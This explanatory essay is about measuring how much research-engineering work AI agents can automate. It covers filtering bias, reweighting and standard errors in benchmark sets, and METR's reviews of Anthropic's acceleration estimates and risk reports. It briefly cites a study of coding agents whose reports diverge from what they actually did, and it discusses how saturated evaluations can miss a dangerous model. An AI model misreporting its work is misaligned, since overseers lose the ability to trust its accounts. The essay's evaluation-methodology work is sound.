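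The makers set each workflow's share of the tasks by rating how often it occurred and how long it took, putting both ratings on a common scale and adding them. The sum doesn't measure working time. Suppose one workflow comes up ten times a month and takes an hour, another comes up once and takes ten hours, and a third comes up ten times and takes ten hours. The third takes 83% of the time but would get only half of the tasks. A lab that wants its score to represent hours should multiply frequency by duration. It also needs decent time records, which are getting harder to collect. In its second study of developers, METR found its time measurements unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

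Quotas also show how much work the old filters leave out. In the invented log, evaluators kept 2% of the tickets that needed the cluster. At that rate, they would need 1,100 such tickets to fill 22 places, but the log has only 200, so they can fill the quota only by changing the filter.

Replacing a dropped ticket with one of the same type keeps the mix of types the same but may change the difficulty. If evaluators work through all 200 cluster tickets to find 22 that run easily, those 22 are probably simpler than the rest. If they have enough human grading and cluster time to use 22 of the first 31, there is much less room for such selection. Evaluators should therefore publish the retention rate for each type as well as the final number of tasks.

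### Logging exclusions

A useful log entry gives the ticket's type, the stage at which it dropped out, the reason, and what keeping it would have required. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports exclusions this way for an analysis that scored agents' finished work on the cases the agents had been able to see. The analysis left out four forecasting tasks because the agents had produced forecasts only for the hidden cases. It also left out one task about code for Nvidia's B300 chip because grading each submission would have taken about 1.5 hours on the chip.

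More money would not have made the forecasts gradable on the visible cases, but anyone with a B300 could grade the other task in 1.5 hours, and readers can decide whether that is too much. An entry that said only "unsuitable" would hide this difference. The log should also separate faulty tasks from work that nobody has found a way to test.

### What a balanced set costs

Suppose a code change takes two staff hours to prepare and any other ticket takes ten. The balanced set of 110 tasks would then take 660 hours, compared with 290 for the original 109. Evaluators could save some of the extra time by taking somewhat fewer of the ten-hour tickets and reweighting the result. A set with 50 code changes, 15 tickets that need the cluster, 15 that need team context and 8 that need judgement would take 480 hours, and its score would be only slightly less precise.

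Human grading adds work for every new model. If 55 tasks need a person to read each result, three attempts at each task make 165 results, or about a month's work at an hour each. It is faster to have an automatic judge score everything and people check a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 62% of all attempts. In a sample of 40, it passes 24 and people pass 18, so its pass rate there is 15 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 62% gives 47%. *EvoCowork* included outputs with low, middle and high automatic scores in its human check, even if a band was rare. This helps find different kinds of mistakes, but evaluators have to weight such a sample to match each band's share of all outputs before using it to correct a score.

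Security risks are harder to express in money. Evaluators can often test diagnosis with a read-only copy of the logs and run the rest of the task on a small part of the cluster isolated from live training. This makes the task a little less realistic, but dropping the ticket would lose much more. A team on a secret project could run and grade its own tasks and share only the type of work and the result. Competitors can learn something even from published counts, for instance that a lab now spends a third of its effort on designing chips. Publishing only broad categories reduces that risk, and an outside auditor could see the finer ones.

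Graders' standards also change over time. A team that has spent six months with a very good agent may reject work it would once have accepted. To detect this, evaluators can mix old attempts and human solutions into every new batch without telling graders which are which. If graders passed 45% of the old attempts in spring and only 35% of the same attempts in autumn, they have become stricter, and the newest model's score isn't comparable with the spring scores.

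Changing the task set causes a similar problem. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, cite LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has grown to 1,055 problems. Its makers tested some older models on only 713 or 880 of them, so about 11% of the results are missing, and not at random. In the invented log, the original agent scored 76% on the filtered set, and the later model would score about 71% on a balanced one. A chart of the two scores would show a fall of five points, although the success rate on the whole log rose by 15 points. The lab should rerun the original agent on the new set, or compare the two only on tasks that both have attempted.

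### Reweighting by type of work

A lab that already has a skewed set can correct some of the error by multiplying the success rate on each type of work by that type's share of the work mix, then adding the results. Statisticians call this post-stratification. For the invented log, it gives (0.5 × 80%) + (0.2 × 40%) + (0.2 × 30%) + (0.1 × 20%), which is the correct 56%.

The shares have to come from the lab's own work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about public benchmarks that average over many tasks, since an organisation may mostly need only a few of them. Weighting the four types in the log equally would give 42.5%, which is further from the truth than many people would expect from a set that covers everything equally.

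Reweighting recovers 56% only on average, and a single evaluation could be far from that figure because a few tasks represent many tickets.

| Type of ticket | Tickets in the log | Tasks in the filtered set | Tickets each task represents | Tasks in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained code change | 500 | 100 | 5 | 55 |
| Needs the cluster | 200 | 4 | 50 | 22 |
| Needs team context | 200 | 4 | 50 | 22 |
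| Needs open-ended judgement | 100 | 1 | 100 | 11 |

The result of the one judgement task moves the whole estimate by ten percentage points, depending on whether the agent passes or fails.

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from its average. For each type, evaluators square its share, multiply by p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate on that type, and divide by the number of tasks of that type. They then add the four results and take the square root. For the filtered set, the sum is 0.0004 + 0.0024 + 0.0021 + 0.0016 = 0.0065, so the standard error is about 8 points and the 95% range is roughly 40% to 72%.

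Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the nine tasks that aren't code changes. Adding 1,000 more code changes would reduce the standard error only from 8.1 to 7.8 points. The balanced set has one more task than the filtered set, but its standard error is about 4 points, which gives a range of roughly 48% to 64%.

One warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision. Evaluators calculate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. The 109 filtered tasks have an effective sample size of 31. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses checks like this to stop a few tasks from dominating a reweighted comparison.

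*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) shows how to report an adjustment. It measures the gap between what coding agents did and what they reported, and reweights the results because important details were overrepresented in the sample. It reports the original and adjusted results, the difference between them with its confidence interval, and the range of the weights. The largest weight was less than three times the smallest, and the main estimates moved by less than one percentage point. In the invented log, the largest weight is 20 times the smallest, so readers have good reason to be wary of the adjusted figure.

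### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't help with a type of work that has no tasks. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing* states the same limit for its own method, which covers the task types in a benchmark but "not absent tasks or arbitrary deployment traffic". If evaluators in the invented log had dropped their only judgement task, they would have no result to weight by judgement work's 10% share. They could scale the other three types' shares up to 100% and report 60%, but this assumes that the agent handles judgement work as well as the rest. Without that assumption, the rate could be from 54% to 64%.

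Reweighting also fails if the kept tickets are easier than dropped tickets of the same type. Suppose the agent solves 85% of the kept code changes but would solve 80% of all code changes. The kept cluster tickets are mostly simple monitoring jobs, and it solves 80% of them but would solve only 40% of all cluster tickets. The reweighted score is then 66.5%, so more than half of the original 20-point error remains, and the standard error doesn't include it.

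Splitting cluster work into monitoring and diagnosis would help, but each of the smaller groups would have even fewer tasks. Another option is to weight tasks by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did this after rewriting benchmark prompts in different writing styles. Rewriting succeeded more often at some difficulty levels than others, so the surviving prompts could overrepresent easy questions. The researchers grouped the original prompts by how well all their models did on them, then weighted each group to match its share of the original prompts.

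They could do this because models had attempted every original prompt. A lab has no such scores for its dropped tickets. It could ask engineers from outside the team to estimate the difficulty of a random sample of tickets before filtering starts, but a trial on dropped tickets gives better evidence than these guesses.

### Whether a filtered set is good enough

A balanced set takes a lot of work to build, and some uses don't need one. A filtered set usually still ranks models correctly, as Li's comparison of SWE-bench versions suggests. A lab can also run a filtered set on every new model within hours, so the lab may notice a sudden improvement long before people have graded anything.

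If filtering mostly removes hard work, it also errs on the side of safety, because the score is too high and a lab that acts on it will take precautions too early rather than too late. If an agent solves 10% of the kept tickets and does no better on the dropped ones, it can do at most 10% of the work. That would be reassuring if the danger were an agent that could replace researchers.

But a high score can't reassure anyone in this way. If the agent solves 98% of the kept tickets, the same reasoning shows only that it can do at most 98% of the work. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* made this objection about a developer whose research evaluations were all close to saturation, saying that such results gave very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. The thread also doubted that AI was speeding up the developer's staff as much as they believed, so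 the objection doesn't assume that the danger had already arrived.

The safety argument also depends on the dropped work being harder than the work that was kept. OpenAI's agents did better at monitoring training runs than at most other work, and evaluators sometimes remove tasks because models can already do them. A task set that omits such work could give a dangerous model a low score.

Overestimating how much work AI can automate can make a lab more careful about safety, but it can also lead an investor or a government to plan for job losses that won't happen yet. In the invented log, reporting 76% instead of 56% would cut the estimate of the work left for people from 44% to 24%.

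### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is a good test of both sides because it relied heavily on benchmark results. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR warned that this estimate could overstate the acceleration if the faster improvement was limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade and didn't extend to "messy" ones.

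Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports results for the main benchmark measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs.

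The benchmarks were useful as a warning because they pointed to faster progress. METR had further evidence of this, which Anthropic redacted, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But the benchmarks were poor at showing whether the speedup was closer to a factor of 1.1, which would be a small change, or 2.9, which would mean nearly three years of progress in one. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger.

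The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has no such restriction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models. To meet it, overall capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

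That reading is reasonable if progress on messy work has kept up. METR's update two weeks later described models as improving at judgement but still weaker at it than at coding, and Newsroom America adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published evidence whether progress on such work has also doubled.

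Cotra makes another argument that doesn't use benchmarks of messy work. Because research also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find, doubling overall progress might require making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. That is close to Cotra's figure, but it comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

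The restriction can easily get lost when people repeat the result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) open *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with METR's estimate that Anthropic is "making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate". They include METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but don't mention well-specified tasks there. They call METR's report the biggest influence on their new forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Replacing researchers would require open-ended judgement, so if progress on that has lagged, a forecast based on the doubled pace will tend to be too early.

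### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates the danger from its models and defends those estimates. In the February 2026 report, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

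METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and a test of full automation would miss that danger.

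METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, which suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. A program could score most of the tasks in those evaluations, which supports the safety argument for filtered sets. The evaluations were still informative because the model had not reached their ceiling.

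ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore consistent with that indicator, but "roughly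 two" would have been much more informative.

The February and August reports support the objection to saturated tests. Anthropic had to fall back on surveys and indirect signs of acceleration, which are harder to interpret, and challenging the result took an outside group with access to private data. A lab can reasonably keep a filtered set as an easy-to-run alarm, but it should start building tasks for the missing types of work while scores are still well below the maximum.

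### A short reporting form

A lab can report most of what readers need in half a page without revealing any code. The form below describes one possible result for the filtered set from the invented log.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | All tickets from the research team, each counted once |
| Period | July to September 2026 |
| Counts at each stage | 1,000 recorded; 525 clear and automatically checkable; 150 that run without the cluster or colleagues; 109 in the final set |
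| Exclusions by reason | No usable test: 380. Needs the cluster: 190. Needs unwritten team knowledge: 185. No agreed standard for a good result: 95. Confidential: 25. Unstable tests: 16 |
| Score by work type | Code changes: 80 of 100. Cluster: 2 of 4. Team context: 1 of 4. Open-ended judgement: 0 of 1 |
| Overall score | 76% unweighted; 55% reweighted, with a standard error of about 8 points |

The counts by type are especially useful because they let readers notice when a result depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects to people drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 of METR's tasks. That criticism was possible because METR had published the details of each task.

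A lab with these results might be tempted to announce that "AI can now do 76% of our research engineering." An accurate version is longer:

"Our agent solved 83 of 109 tasks made from last quarter's 1,000 research tickets, but 100 of those tasks were self-contained code changes, which make up only half of the tickets. Reweighting the results to match the mix of tickets gives a solve rate of about 55%, with a range of roughly 40% to 70% even if the tasks are typical of their types. The other nine tasks are too few to show how well the agent handles the other half of the tickets."
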